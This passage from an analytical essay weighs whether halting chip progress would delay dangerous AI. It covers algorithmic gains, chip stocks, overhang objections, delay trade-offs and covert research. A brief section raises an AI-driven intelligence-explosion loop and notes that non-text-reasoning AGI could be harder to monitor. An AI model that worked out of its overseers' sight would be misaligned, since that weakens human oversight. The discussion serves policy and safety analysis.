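All of these calculations assume that algorithms would keep improving at the same pace after a freeze. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. The 2024 study had implied that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of that gain, Gundlach and colleagues removed the period's main innovations from modern models and measured how much efficiency fell with each removal. In small models, the innovations they tested explained less than a 10-fold gain. They estimated from other published work that the remaining innovations added less than another 10-fold, so the total was below 100-fold.

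Gundlach and colleagues then repeated the comparison at different amounts of compute and found that some innovations help much more in large training runs than in small ones. The most important was the switch from LSTMs, older networks that read text one piece at a time, to transformers, which process a whole passage in parallel and underlie today's language models. They estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold at the amounts of compute that leading developers used in 2023. They attribute 72% of that gain, measured in logarithms, to the switch to transformers, which makes the switch alone worth about 350-fold. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data contributed a factor of 3.7, and improvements that work equally well at any scale contributed a factor of only 2.6.

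Ten years of better algorithms might have brought only a 20-fold gain for a developer limited to 10^16 FLOPs, a tiny amount by current standards. Moore's Law gives a 32-fold gain over the same time. Much of what people call algorithmic progress therefore appeared only because developers kept increasing their compute.

A hardware freeze would then slow two of the three factors in the formula. Suppose algorithmic gains grew in step with training compute. Price-performance accounts for about a quarter of the growth in training compute, so a freeze would also remove about a quarter of the algorithmic gains. A three-year wait would then become four years. If only 72% of the gains depended on compute, as the transformer's share suggests, the wait would be about 3.8 years. These figures are rough because a single change of architecture may not be typical of future progress.

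The same assumption implies a much longer delay if spending is nearly flat. When spending grows 1.1-fold a year, price-performance supplies about 80% of the growth in compute. If algorithmic gains depended entirely on compute growth, freezing price-performance would stretch a three-year wait to more than fifteen years. This is an extreme case, since some algorithmic improvements work at any scale, but flat spending combined with scale-dependent algorithms could turn a delay of months into one of many years.

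Compute may also limit how fast researchers find new algorithms, because they test ideas by training models. An idea that helps only in very large runs can look useless in a small experiment, and a researcher without much compute may discard it. Researchers would keep the compute they already have if price-performance froze, so the search for algorithms would probably slow gradually.

### What if AI does the research?

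Slower chips could cause less delay if AI systems take over AI research and speed up progress in algorithms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives two reasons why algorithms could benefit early. Improving them is intellectual work, which AI may be able to do before it can build a fab. Developers can also use a better training algorithm in their next model, whereas a better chip takes years to design and manufacture.

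If automation doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, so that efficiency grew 9-fold a year instead of 3-fold, the three-year wait would shrink to 2.1 years. Freezing chip price-performance would then lengthen the wait only to 2.4 years, restoring about three of the ten months lost to automation.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, warns of a loop in which AI systems write better AI software, which makes them better at writing the next version, all on the same chips. If each round came faster than the last, AI could become extremely powerful very quickly despite hardware limits. Slower chips could postpone the start of this loop but would do little to slow it once it was running.

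It is unclear whether the loop would speed up or fizzle out. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing up the work and combining the results might hold back even millions of automated researchers. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, also writing for Epoch AI, said in November 2025 that both sides of the debate were relying on shakier data and assumptions than most people realised, and that experiments were the best way to improve them.

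Evidence since then shows that researchers are using AI more, but it does not yet show that algorithms are improving faster. People working on Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, completed a piece of very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently been doubling about every month.

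Those agents need chips, so a chip shortage would limit how many automated researchers a company could run. But counting chips alone overstates the limit. Epoch AI also finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### The chips that already exist

How long a restriction would delay dangerous AI also depends on the chips already sold. Epoch AI measures their total computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. It converts between chips by comparing how many operations on 8-bit numbers each can perform in a second (*AI Chip Sales*). One Google TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

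Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier, according to Epoch AI. About 13 million of those were sold in 2025. If chip designs then stopped improving and fabs kept their output at the 2025 average, the stock would double in about a year and a half and triple in about three years.

Actual production has been growing, with the computing power of the chips sold each quarter rising about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales in 2026 follow that trend, the stock will pass 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. Growth was roughly 6-fold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown but can't rule out chance, or a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips reaches buyers.

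With growth this fast, chips made in the last two years make up most of the stock, so the effect of stopping production depends heavily on when it stops. If production had stopped at the end of 2024, the world would have had a third of the compute it actually had at the end of 2025. Fast growth also makes old chips less important while production continues, but they would become more important if it stopped.

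Stopping chip production would delay dangerous AI much longer than freezing chip design. If the compute available for training stopped growing and algorithms kept improving 3-fold a year, a three-year wait would become 7.4 years. But a developer could get more chips by taking them from other users. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so a single project that took over all of it would have had 7 to 10 times as much compute as OpenAI. That increase would shorten the wait to between 5.3 and 5.7 years. No company is likely to acquire all the world's AI chips, but a government might pool the chips in its own country, and any developer can use a larger share of its own chips for training.

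Chips in storage would add a little more, because buyers take time to install them. Epoch AI estimates that 12 million to 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, out of 20 million sold. If a halt had begun then, the running total could still have risen by 25% to 67% as buyers installed the rest. But chips wear out, generally after several years, though experts disagree about how many. Retirements would therefore matter little at first, but would start to shrink the stock if a halt went on for long.

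### Hard drives after the 2011 floods

Nobody has halted chip production on purpose, so the best evidence on how it would recover comes from accidents in related industries. In October 2011, floods in Thailand hit the centre of a region that made a quarter of the world's hard drives. Western Digital restarted one flooded plant that December, while other plants stayed closed until March 2012. Hard drive shipments took until September 2012 to recover.

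Gwern used the floods to test whether a technology catches up after an interruption. His version of Kryder's law, the hard-drive counterpart of Moore's Law, holds that prices halve every twelve months. He had bought a 1.5-terabyte drive for $51 in March 2011, so about $50 should have bought 3 terabytes a year later. Instead, a 3-terabyte drive cost $200 and a 1.5-terabyte one cost $100. Because prices had doubled rather than halved, he estimated that the floods had set hard drives back by two years.

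A reader of his essay objected that a temporary shortage is not evidence of what drives cost to manufacture. Hard drive research had continued during the floods, so the reader saw no particular reason for drives to cost more in 2013, after the plants had reopened, than the trend from 1990 to 2010 predicted. The reader also argued that investors would pay to replace destroyed factories as long as they expected a good return.

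Gwern expected prices to start falling again at the old rate from their new, higher level. His four written predictions all proved too optimistic.

| Date | Gwern's prediction (gigabytes per dollar) | Actual figure |
|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | 26.6 | 22.3 |
| August 2013 | 40 | 23.3 |
| March 2014 | 53.6 | 30 |
| August 2014 | 79 | 33 |

The reader's forecast was even less accurate. The drive Gwern bought in March 2011 held about 29 gigabytes per dollar, so a dollar bought less storage in August 2013 than it had before the floods. Backblaze, which buys hard drives in bulk to store customers' backups, paid 4 cents per gigabyte in September 2011. Its price then rose to as much as 6 cents and did not return to 4 cents until September 2013. Industry commentators had predicted a recovery within three months to a year.

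Gwern's predictions may have failed partly because he assumed too fast a trend. Backblaze's average cost fell by 45% between January 2009 and January 2011, so it was halving about every 2.3 years, not every year. From August 2012 to August 2014, the best price Gwern could find per gigabyte fell by 39%, nearly the same rate. The two series aren't strictly comparable, since Gwern's follows the cheapest drive in a shop and Backblaze's follows a company's average purchase. But together they suggest that prices soon went back to falling at close to their earlier rate, and that the industry did not make up the two or three years it had lost. Backblaze's cost later fell more slowly, by only 26% between January 2015 and January 2017.

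The hard-drive industry was also changing in other ways around the time of the floods. Mergers had reduced it from scores of manufacturers to three, and Gwern points out that firms with so few competitors have less reason to cut prices. Backblaze noted that the two largest manufacturers were absorbing companies they had bought, and that customers were turning from desktop computers to tablets. Nobody can separate the effects of these changes from those of the floods, because there is no second hard-drive industry that had the mergers but not the floods.

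The chip industry is similarly concentrated, and its manufacturers learn by producing in quantity, so interrupting production could also delay later improvements. But demand for AI chips is growing very fast, whereas many hard drive buyers were losing interest, and strong demand gives investors a reason to rebuild quickly. The floods also interrupted production while research continued, so they are better evidence about a temporary halt in making chips than about a freeze on designing them. If chips behaved like hard drives, developers could lose two years or more of price declines from a production halt of a few months. Price-performance currently improves 1.49-fold a year, so losing two years of improvement would reduce what a fixed budget buys by a little more than half. If spending and algorithms stayed on their present trends, developers would make up that loss in about four months.

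## Would a delay make the outcome safer?

On present trends, a freeze on chip progress would add about six months to a three-year wait for dangerous AI. The delay would lower the risk only if people used the time to make AI safer, or if AI arrived in a form that was easier to handle. If a system would have a 20% chance of destroying humanity whether it arrived in 2030 or 2031, a year's delay would give people one more year of life but leave the risk at 20%.

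### What people could do with the time

Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that delaying AI by even a year or two could be worth a large effort. Safety research and policy work would continue during that time. Relations between governments change often, so an agreement that is impossible one year may be possible the next. Public opinion can turn within weeks, as it did in February 2020, and a short delay might win support for a longer one. But a year could also bring a war or a less cautious government. Her point about changing circumstances is therefore strongest for people who think the present outlook is bad, because a random change is then more likely to improve it.

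An extra month just before dangerous AI arrives is probably more useful than an extra month now. By then researchers will have more powerful models to study and a clearer idea of what they are facing, according to *Cruxes for overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts. Bostrom (2026) builds a model on the same idea in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He assumes that safety research progresses at a moderate rate until AGI exists, then very fast for some weeks or months, fast for about another year, and more slowly after that. In many versions of the model, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause before releasing it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This conclusion depends heavily on the assumed rates, which nobody has measured.

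If Bostrom is right about the timing, a chip freeze is a clumsy way to gain time. New chips take years to move from research to data centres, so a freeze that began at the last moment would change almost nothing. An earlier freeze would lengthen the final stretch of AI development, but also the stages before it. If the final stretch would otherwise last two years, and better chips account for 15% of progress, the freeze would add about four months to it.

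### The overhang objection

Some critics argue that a restriction could make the outcome worse by creating an overhang, which would allow a sudden jump when the restriction ended. In a 2023 version of the argument, governments forbid larger training runs but leave chip research alone because so many industries want better chips. If price-performance doubles every two and a half years, developers could buy 16 times as much compute for the same money after a ten-year pause, or 256 times as much after twenty years, and use all of it at once.

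On this view, a jump is dangerous because developers make complicated systems safe by trial and correction. When each system is only a little more capable than the last, they can find faults while the faults are still mild and use the older, tested system to help check the new one. After a jump, the first serious fault might appear in a system that nobody can correct. Governments could lift the pause in stages, but the compute that developers are allowed to use would still grow faster than it would have without a pause. Existing models would also improve during the pause, since cheaper chips let a model make many attempts at a problem and check its own work.

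A reader of the essay *Against “argument from overhang risk”* estimated that after a three-year pause, developers could start a training run about 32,000 times larger than before. He multiplied a 64-fold gain from chips by 64 from algorithms and 8 from spending. His figure for chips assumes that they become four times better every year, far faster than the 1.49-fold growth a year that Epoch AI measured. With Epoch AI's rate for chips, 3-fold yearly gains from algorithms and the reader's figure for spending, the training run would be about 700 times larger.

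That is still enormous, but without a pause, effective compute would have grown about 3,400-fold over the same three years at the present rate of 15-fold a year. Developers would therefore come out of the pause less advanced than if it had never happened. The objection is that they would then catch up too fast for anyone to correct mistakes along the way.

### Stored chips and stored algorithms

The 2023 argument is about pausing AI training while chip research continues. If governments do pause training, the argument is therefore a reason to slow chip research too. Halting chip progress without pausing training raises a different worry, that algorithms will keep improving and then suddenly get better hardware to run on.

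The outcome depends on whether chip research stops or only chip sales do. Suppose price-performance would otherwise have grown 1.4-fold a year and a restriction lasts five years. If engineers kept designing better chips and companies stored the designs, a dollar would buy about 5.4 times as much compute once the restriction ended (7.3 times at Epoch AI's newer rate). If research had stopped too, price-performance would start growing again from its old level.

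When effective compute grows 15-fold a year, even the 5.4-fold jump equals only seven or eight months of ordinary progress. Factories would also need time to turn stored designs into chips. If fabs kept making the old designs at their 2025 pace for five more years, the world's stock would grow from about 20 million H100-equivalents to 85 million. Switching to designs 5.4 times as good would then add about 70 million in the first year, not quite doubling the total, whereas the actual stock tripled in 2025.

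Few unused algorithmic improvements would build up during a halt in chip progress, because developers can use most of them on existing hardware. If algorithmic efficiency grew 3-fold a year throughout a five-year halt, developers would already have benefited from the whole 243-fold gain when the halt ended. With flat spending, better chips would then raise the growth of effective compute from 3-fold to 4.2-fold a year, which would be faster growth but not a sudden jump. The exceptions are methods that help only in very large training runs, which developers could not use until compute grew.

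A training pause would build up far more unused progress than slowing Moore's Law would, because developers couldn't use better chips or better algorithms in large runs. If research on both continued at full speed, their combined gains could reach about 1,300-fold over five years.

AI Impacts makes a similar distinction. It argues that an overhang matters only if the restriction ends suddenly or people evade it, and if progress can then return to where it would have been. A limit on the size of training runs could end suddenly if a court struck it down, or if a government repealed it after a rival's breakthrough. AI Impacts says the overhang argument "clearly doesn't apply" to policies that raise the cost of compute. That is about right for a halt to chip research, but too strong for a ban that leaves finished chip designs unused.

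### Would progress catch up?

A further reply also applies to training pauses. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* points out that a pause would reduce demand for nearly everything AI progress requires. Companies would invest less in chips, factories and research, and fewer people would enter the field. Some of this work also has to happen in sequence. AI Impacts gives the example of a 10^28 FLOP run, which would go better if the developer had done a 10^27 FLOP run a year earlier. A developer that skipped the smaller run might waste much of the larger run's compute.

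The essay also discusses how quickly developers would use up an overhang. Suppose the last stretch before superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would have taken two years without a pause. A pause would then reduce safety researchers' working time only if developers finished that stretch in less than two years afterwards, and would reduce it much only if they finished in months.

Several readers disagreed, noting that Nvidia also sells chips for video games and that companies would keep buying chips to run their existing models. They also argued that a pause might have to last five years or more before it put anyone off a career in AI. The readers have a point about demand, since the leading developers hold only a small share of the world's AI compute, though some other buyers were counting on better models. One reader who worried about overhangs still favoured restricting chip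 factories. He argued that if a large factory opens five years late, nobody can make up the lost time as quickly as they could with software.

Other technologies provide some evidence. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where something external stopped a technology, its main input kept improving, and the technology then returned rapidly to its old trend. The graphs came from a 135-entry database of costs and production and from 21 historical case studies. None of the graphs matched the pattern well.

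The closest match was the land speed record. It stopped rising in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and made no large gains until 1963. In the meantime, engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. After a jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, speeds rose extremely fast for two years, then stalled again just short of the old trend. Few people were spending much money on fast cars, so the record may be a poor guide to an industry that attracts hundreds of billions of dollars.

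Optical cables look more like an overhang on a graph, because progress paused and then fully recovered. But the technology itself caused the pause, since the next generation of cables needed three changes to work together. Americans drank less after the United States ended Prohibition in 1933 than they had before it began, which doesn't suggest that stored-up industrial progress had suddenly made alcohol cheap. A reader proposed the growth of the American navy between the world wars as another example, but the reply in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* was that the size of a navy mostly reflects the international situation.

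AI Impacts concludes that an overhang is possible but shouldn't be expected by default. It suggests that governments rarely lift restrictions completely, and that investors and skilled workers move elsewhere while the restrictions last. The search covered several hundred graphs, but it is weaker evidence than that number suggests, because only technologies whose inputs improved during an external pause could have shown the pattern, and there may have been very few of those. Another reader told AI Impacts that AI may be unusual. Progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may be limited by compute, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. This is a good reason to distrust the comparison for training pauses, but a much weaker one for a halt to chip research, because compute would then stop, or nearly stop, getting cheaper.

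### Which kind of AI would come first?

Slower progress in chips could also change what kind of advanced AI gets built. Developers can make a system more capable by using known methods with more compute or by finding better methods. If hardware stops improving, finding better methods becomes relatively more attractive.

There are reasons to want the first AGI to come from brute-force computing. A system that needs an enormous data centre is easy to find, and few organisations can build one. If someone discovered a method that needed a thousandth of the compute, far more people could use it. One reader of *Against "argument from overhang risk"* adds that today's language models do much of their reasoning in text that people can read, so pushing researchers towards other methods might produce a first AGI that is harder to monitor.

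The case for insight is that people may handle a technology better when they understand it. Grace suggests moving money from large, poorly understood systems to work that would explain them, or "theory before scaling". But scarce chips reward people for getting the same capability from fewer chips, which they can do without learning what a system will pursue, so slowing chip progress would not by itself produce the understanding she wants.

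Slowing Moore's Law may have little effect on how companies develop AI, because compute is already expensive enough to give them good reason to look for efficient methods. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* doubts that AI companies are doing obviously inefficient research that a restriction on compute would accidentally improve.

Gwern reasoned that slower chips make brain emulation less likely to arrive before AI built from scratch. Whether a freeze would have this effect depends on how much computing power emulation needs, and the estimates he cites vary enormously. If emulation needs only 10^18 operations a second, about 250 H100s could already supply them, and a freeze would make little difference. If it needs 10^43, all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would fall short by a factor of about 10^20, and emulation would be out of reach for a very long time even without a freeze.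 A freeze could change the order only if the requirement lies in between. These comparisons are rough because an H100 reaches its top speed only on 8-bit numbers, which may not be precise enough for simulating a brain.

Some people want brain emulation to arrive before AI built from scratch because they hope emulated researchers would help with safety. Others distrust copied minds and prefer the opposite order. The question is less practical in 2026 than it was in 2012, because companies now sell AI systems that write software and nobody has emulated a human brain.

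### The costs of waiting

A chip freeze would make computing more expensive for everybody, including weather forecasters and drug designers as well as AI companies. If compute per dollar would otherwise have grown 1.4-fold a year, then after a five-year freeze a dollar would buy less than a fifth of the compute it would have bought without one. Gwern notes that many business arrangements depend on Moore's Law continuing for another decade or more. In return, the freeze would delay AI by seven or eight months. A limit only on large training runs would spare most other users of computers.

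Delay also postpones whatever good advanced AI could do. About 170,000 people die every day, Bostrom writes, and a superintelligent AI that served people well might cure most of the diseases that kill them. He sets out the trade-off with a simple calculation. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it lengthens the average life when

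(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the benefit. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the same calculation would give 33%.

The calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting for safer methods, the best delay is usually less than ten years. The best delay is longest when safety progress is fairly slow but steady. It is short when progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes low, and also when progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little. If progress is very slow and the risk is high enough, it is better never to build the system.

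As a rule of thumb, waiting another year is worthwhile in this model if it raises the chance of a good outcome by a larger percentage than the share of people who die that year. Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of one in 40 a year. If the risk is 20%, the chance of a good outcome is 80%, so safety work would have to lower the risk by about two percentage points a year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of eight billion people. At that rate, a fall of about 0.6 points would be enough. Bostrom's constant rate gives the right average lifespan but puts too many deaths in the first years, so it makes short delays look about three times as harmful as they are.

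Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. Someone who also counts all future generations would accept a much longer wait for a small reduction in the risk of extinction, as his earlier work showed. In an online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that counting only living people is the correct standard. The mathematician Olle Häggström (*Full speed ahead*) calls the case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could be reasonable for humanity as a whole. It also warns that selfish people who care about their own survival would accept more risk, so safer methods might encourage them to go ahead sooner.

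Old and sick people have the most to gain from an early launch of superintelligence, while a healthy 20-year-old has less to lose by waiting. Medical progress without superintelligence would weaken the case for hurrying. Grace thinks narrower AI systems could do a lot for medicine and longevity, and Bostrom agrees that effective anti-ageing treatments could justify a much later launch. A chip freeze would also slow this kind of medical AI, unlike a rule aimed only at the most capable general systems.

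A delay would also leave humanity exposed for longer to other dangers, such as engineered diseases, without help from advanced AI. Nick Beckstead argued in 2015, in a passage that Grace quotes, that faster AI could therefore reduce total exposure to extreme catastrophes. His argument assumes that the world survives AI itself. If all other dangers together had a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, a six-month delay would add 0.05 percentage points to the risk. The delay would still make humanity safer overall if safety work in those months lowered the risk from AI by more than that.

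### How hard is it to make AI safe?

Much of the disagreement about delay comes from different starting assumptions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anybody builds it with methods like today's. As Bostrom describes their position, they want an indefinite worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. On their assumptions, a six-month delay from a chip freeze would be far too short to solve the problem, though it might give governments time to agree on something stronger. They also have less reason to fear an overhang, because they think a gradual approach would end in disaster too.

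Opponents of a pause often assume that researchers learn to control AI mainly by working with increasingly capable systems, and that the early failures will be survivable. If so, making progress gradual matters more than delaying it, and an overhang could destroy the conditions that make success likely. Opponents also have to assume that lessons from harmless systems apply to dangerous ones, and that people will recognise roughly when the danger begins. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* questions this last assumption, because someone who expects trouble at the tenth level of capability may meet it at the seventh.

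Few AI researchers have been as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares. In a survey Grace reported in 2022, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5% to 10%. If that estimate is right, a six-month delay could reduce the risk by at most 5 to 10 percentage points, and only if safety work during the delay eliminated the risk entirely.

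## Why might a restriction drive research underground?

The estimates of delay so far assume that everyone obeys the restriction. Many critics expect that some people would continue their research in secret, and that they would be the least careful ones. If the critics are right, a restriction could slow AI down and still make it more dangerous.

### From nanotechnology to AI pauses

Joy's critics raised this objection within months of his call for relinquishment. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (Extropy Institute, May 2000), the philosopher Max More asked how anyone could stop every company, government and hidden group from working on genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Governments had failed to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. More put the chance of a successful worldwide relinquishment at practically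 zero. He thought a partial one would be worse than none, because it would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition".

Kurzweil (2000) gave the best-known version of the objection in *Promise and Peril*. He wrote that giving up broad fields of technology would push them underground, where neither ethics nor regulation would restrain the work, and that terrorists and other unstable people "would have a monopoly on deadly expertise". But he supported narrow bans, such as a guideline against building nanotechnology that could copy itself in a natural environment. He objected to broad bans because he saw nanotechnology as the result of countless projects with different aims, all making things smaller, which no government could close down as it might a single programme. A narrow ban also leaves researchers with plenty of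 legal work, so fewer of them have a reason to hide.

Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, made this objection in an interview that June. Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM* quotes him as saying that a relinquishment that is not "absolutely 100 percent effective" is not effective at all. If it is 99.99% effective, he said, the 0.01% who ignore it will be the ones who develop the technology.

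In 2023 critics applied the argument to AI. *Against an AI Research Moratorium*, a reply to calls for a six-month halt, treats the halt as a game in which a group can stop, refuse openly, or "stealth-defect" by announcing that it has stopped while carrying on. Because a group that really stops loses power to one that only pretends to, the essay predicts a covert arms race, which the most secretive and paranoid groups would probably win. Another essay from that year, which also warned about overhangs, predicted that illegal laboratories would form in countries that paused, that the researchers least concerned about safety would go to work for laboratories elsewhere, and that governments outside the pause would try to attract investment while they could.

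Most of these writers were arguing against bans on research. A rule that only slowed chip progress would leave AI research legal, so companies could openly keep training models on the chips they had. Anyone breaking the rule would have to make or obtain better chips in secret, which is a different task from hiding research.

The objection still matters for chip restrictions because some of their advocates would also restrict research to keep algorithms from improving. MIRI's draft agreement covers both, as its co-author Scher explains in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). Making some research a crime gives people who want to continue it a reason to hide.

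### The four premises

The objection depends on four premises:

1. People still want to do the research after a ban.
2. They can hide it.
3. Hidden research is more dangerous than open research.
4. Hidden research advances fast enough to matter.

Some demand for frontier AI research would almost certainly survive a ban, since success could bring great wealth and military power. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce effort on this research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Most people and companies obey the law, and investors avoid projects that could land them in court. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on how credible enforcement is.

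Demand also depends on what researchers believe about the danger. A reader of *Against an AI Research Moratorium* compared AI developers to people paid to push a bus full of children, including their own, towards a cliff, and argued that anyone who understood the cliff was there would stop. Another reader replied that the cliff is hidden in fog, that most of the others pushing don't believe in it, and that one person is enough to keep the bus moving. Persuading most researchers might therefore not be enough, although this argument depends on one remaining developer being able to do the whole job.

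How easily people could hide the research depends partly on how much hardware it needs. According to an analysis Scher cites, developers produced about half of the new algorithms used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But testing an idea at full scale takes far more hardware, which is harder to hide.

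A secret project also has to keep its staff from talking. One reader of *Against an AI Research Moratorium* noted that a company breaking a public promise can't safely ask a candidate whether he would keep quiet about it, because a candidate who says no has already learned the secret. Another pointed to the roughly three-page list of contributors in OpenAI's GPT-4 paper as a sign of how many people could talk. A reader also raised Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests as a possible counterexample, but didn't know how many employees had been involved.

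Hidden research would probably be more dangerous than legal research. A secret team has no outside inspectors, can't freely ask other experts to check its work, and may hurry because it fears discovery. A ban also leaves the research to people willing to break it. Some of them might still be careful about AI, and continue in secret because they fear a less careful rival would get there first. Legal developers are racing one another too, so the difference in danger could be large or fairly small, and nobody has measured it.

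Merkle's percentage doesn't account for how long the work would take. A ban that 0.01% of people ignore fails only if those people can finish the work. They may be able to if the technology requires only knowledge, as Joy feared was true of all three technologies he discussed. But AI, at least with current methods, also requires chips. At the end of 2025, 0.01% of all the AI chips ever sold equaled about 2,000 H100s, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI alone was using. A group with so few chips might still succeed one day, but much later than it would have without the ban.

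Some advocates of a slowdown now plan for an imperfect ban. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Under its plan, the United States and China would find the world's existing AI chips and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. The group estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of the chips, *Introducing Plan A* reports. Merkle would call that a failure, but the AI Futures Project expects that anyone using the missing 1.5% would progress slowly because they would have far less compute than a normal developer.

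### What "underground" can mean

People who warn that research will go underground may mean work by secret private groups, work in secret government programmes, or open work in countries that don't adopt the restriction. These differ in funding, visibility, and what anyone could do about them.

Scher describes private groups of rogue academics and other researchers with few resources, perhaps driven by ideology. He expects them to progress slowly, if at all, unless they find an entirely new approach to AI. He also worries about established companies, which have the skills and hardware to run a forbidden project alongside legal business, though inspectors would know where to find these companies.

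A secret government programme, such as Scher's example of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, would be better at keeping secrets and might have hidden data centres. Other countries might not know it existed.

Researchers in a country outside the agreement could work openly rather than underground. They could publish, hire and raise money as before, so secrecy wouldn't slow them down. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

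Open competition is therefore a bigger problem than secrecy for a restriction that only a few countries adopt. The remedies also differ, because diplomacy, trade and sanctions can influence a country that works in the open, whereas other governments have to find a secret laboratory before they can act against it. Research that moves abroad doesn't necessarily become less careful, since that depends on the host country's laws and developers. Kurzweil's warning about terrorists has little bearing on a rival government.

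### How speed and danger trade off

A simple model, meant as an illustration and not as a forecast, shows how slow hidden research would have to be for a ban to help. Suppose that research advances in equal steps, each with a small chance of causing catastrophe, and that a ban stops all open research. Hidden research continues at a fraction *s* of the open speed, and each hidden step is *k* times as dangerous as an open one. Over a fixed period, as long as the risks are small,

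risk with the ban ≈ *s* × *k* × risk without it

The ban lowers the risk when *s* × *k* is below 1. For example, if hidden steps are five times as dangerous as open ones, the ban lowers the risk only if hidden research runs at less than a fifth of the open speed.

Suppose also that open research would take ten years to reach its goal and carry a 10% risk of catastrophe along the way. The table compares this with hidden research at two speeds, both with *k* = 5.

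| | Open research | Hidden, *s* = 0.1 | Hidden, *s* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk during the first ten years | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Years needed to reach the goal | 10 | 100 | 33 |
| Total risk by the time it gets there | 10% | 41% | 41% |

Over ten years, the ban halves the risk if hidden research runs at a tenth of the speed of open research, but raises it by half if hidden research runs at three tenths of that speed. If somebody is certain to reach the goal eventually, hidden researchers take every step at five times the danger of open research. The total risk is then 41% at either speed, because slower research only postpones the danger.

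Delay could still be very valuable. In 33 or 100 years, safety researchers might learn how to make each step less dangerous, or governments might replace the ban with careful open development. To bring the total risk back to 10% without lifting the ban, safety research would have to make hidden steps five times safer, and the hidden groups would have to use the results. Merkle in effect assumes that somebody will certainly succeed and that the extra time is worth nothing.

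Scher's guess about effort gives a rough idea of *s*. If speed fell in proportion to effort, *s* would be between 0.01 and 0.1, and a ban would backfire only if hidden steps were at least ten times as dangerous. But speed may fall less than effort, because people in a large field duplicate one another's work and a smaller field can concentrate on the best ideas. If speed were proportional to the square root of effort, *s* would be between 0.1 and about 0.3, almost exactly the two cases in the table. The square root is only an assumption, and secrecy would reduce speed further by keeping groups from sharing results. Even so, cutting effort by 90% or more doesn't by itself settle whether a ban would backfire.

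Assuming that every step is equally dangerous probably makes a ban look worse than it is. Early AI systems are too weak to destroy humanity, so most of the danger should come near the end. If all of it came in the last tenth of the path, a hidden group working at a tenth of the open speed, and so taking a hundred years instead of ten, would pose no risk for the first ninety years, however reckless it was.

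A freeze on chip progress would let open research continue, so the model needs another term. If open research continues at a fraction *f* of its earlier speed, the risk over a fixed period changes by a factor of *f* + *s* × *k*. On present trends, freezing price-performance would leave *f* at about 0.85. The freeze would then increase risk if *s* × *k* exceeded 0.15. At *k* = 5, that would happen if hidden research ran at more than 3% of the earlier open speed. A small amount of hidden work could therefore cancel the benefit of a freeze. But because a freeze would slow AI so little, researchers would have little reason to hide, and *s* might be close to zero.

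### What secret groups would lose

Some writers would welcome a move underground. One contributor to an online discussion argued that the main danger comes from thousands of AI researchers who can talk freely to one another. Each breakthrough builds on earlier ones, and nobody else can build on what a secret team can't announce. Secret teams also couldn't sell AI services or raise money from ordinary investors. The contributor doubted that anyone could drive AI research underground, and assumed that many thousands of person-years of difficult work remained before AI could cause extinction. If only a little work remained, slowing it would help much less.

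*Against an AI Research Moratorium* opposes a halt but supports part of this reply. It argues that a halt probably would not slow development much, because many groups could fund large research budgets from past success. But it also says that teams working in secret tend to be slower than open ones and to make more persistent mistakes. One reader inferred that if the three leading laboratories stop and the fourth continues in secret, AI is delayed by the leaders' head start plus whatever time the fourth loses to secrecy.

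Those persistent mistakes could also be about safety. A team that can't show its work to outsiders may take longer to build a powerful system, but it may also miss a flaw that an outsider would have found. Secrecy would then reduce *s* and raise *k*, which makes the net effect hard to predict.

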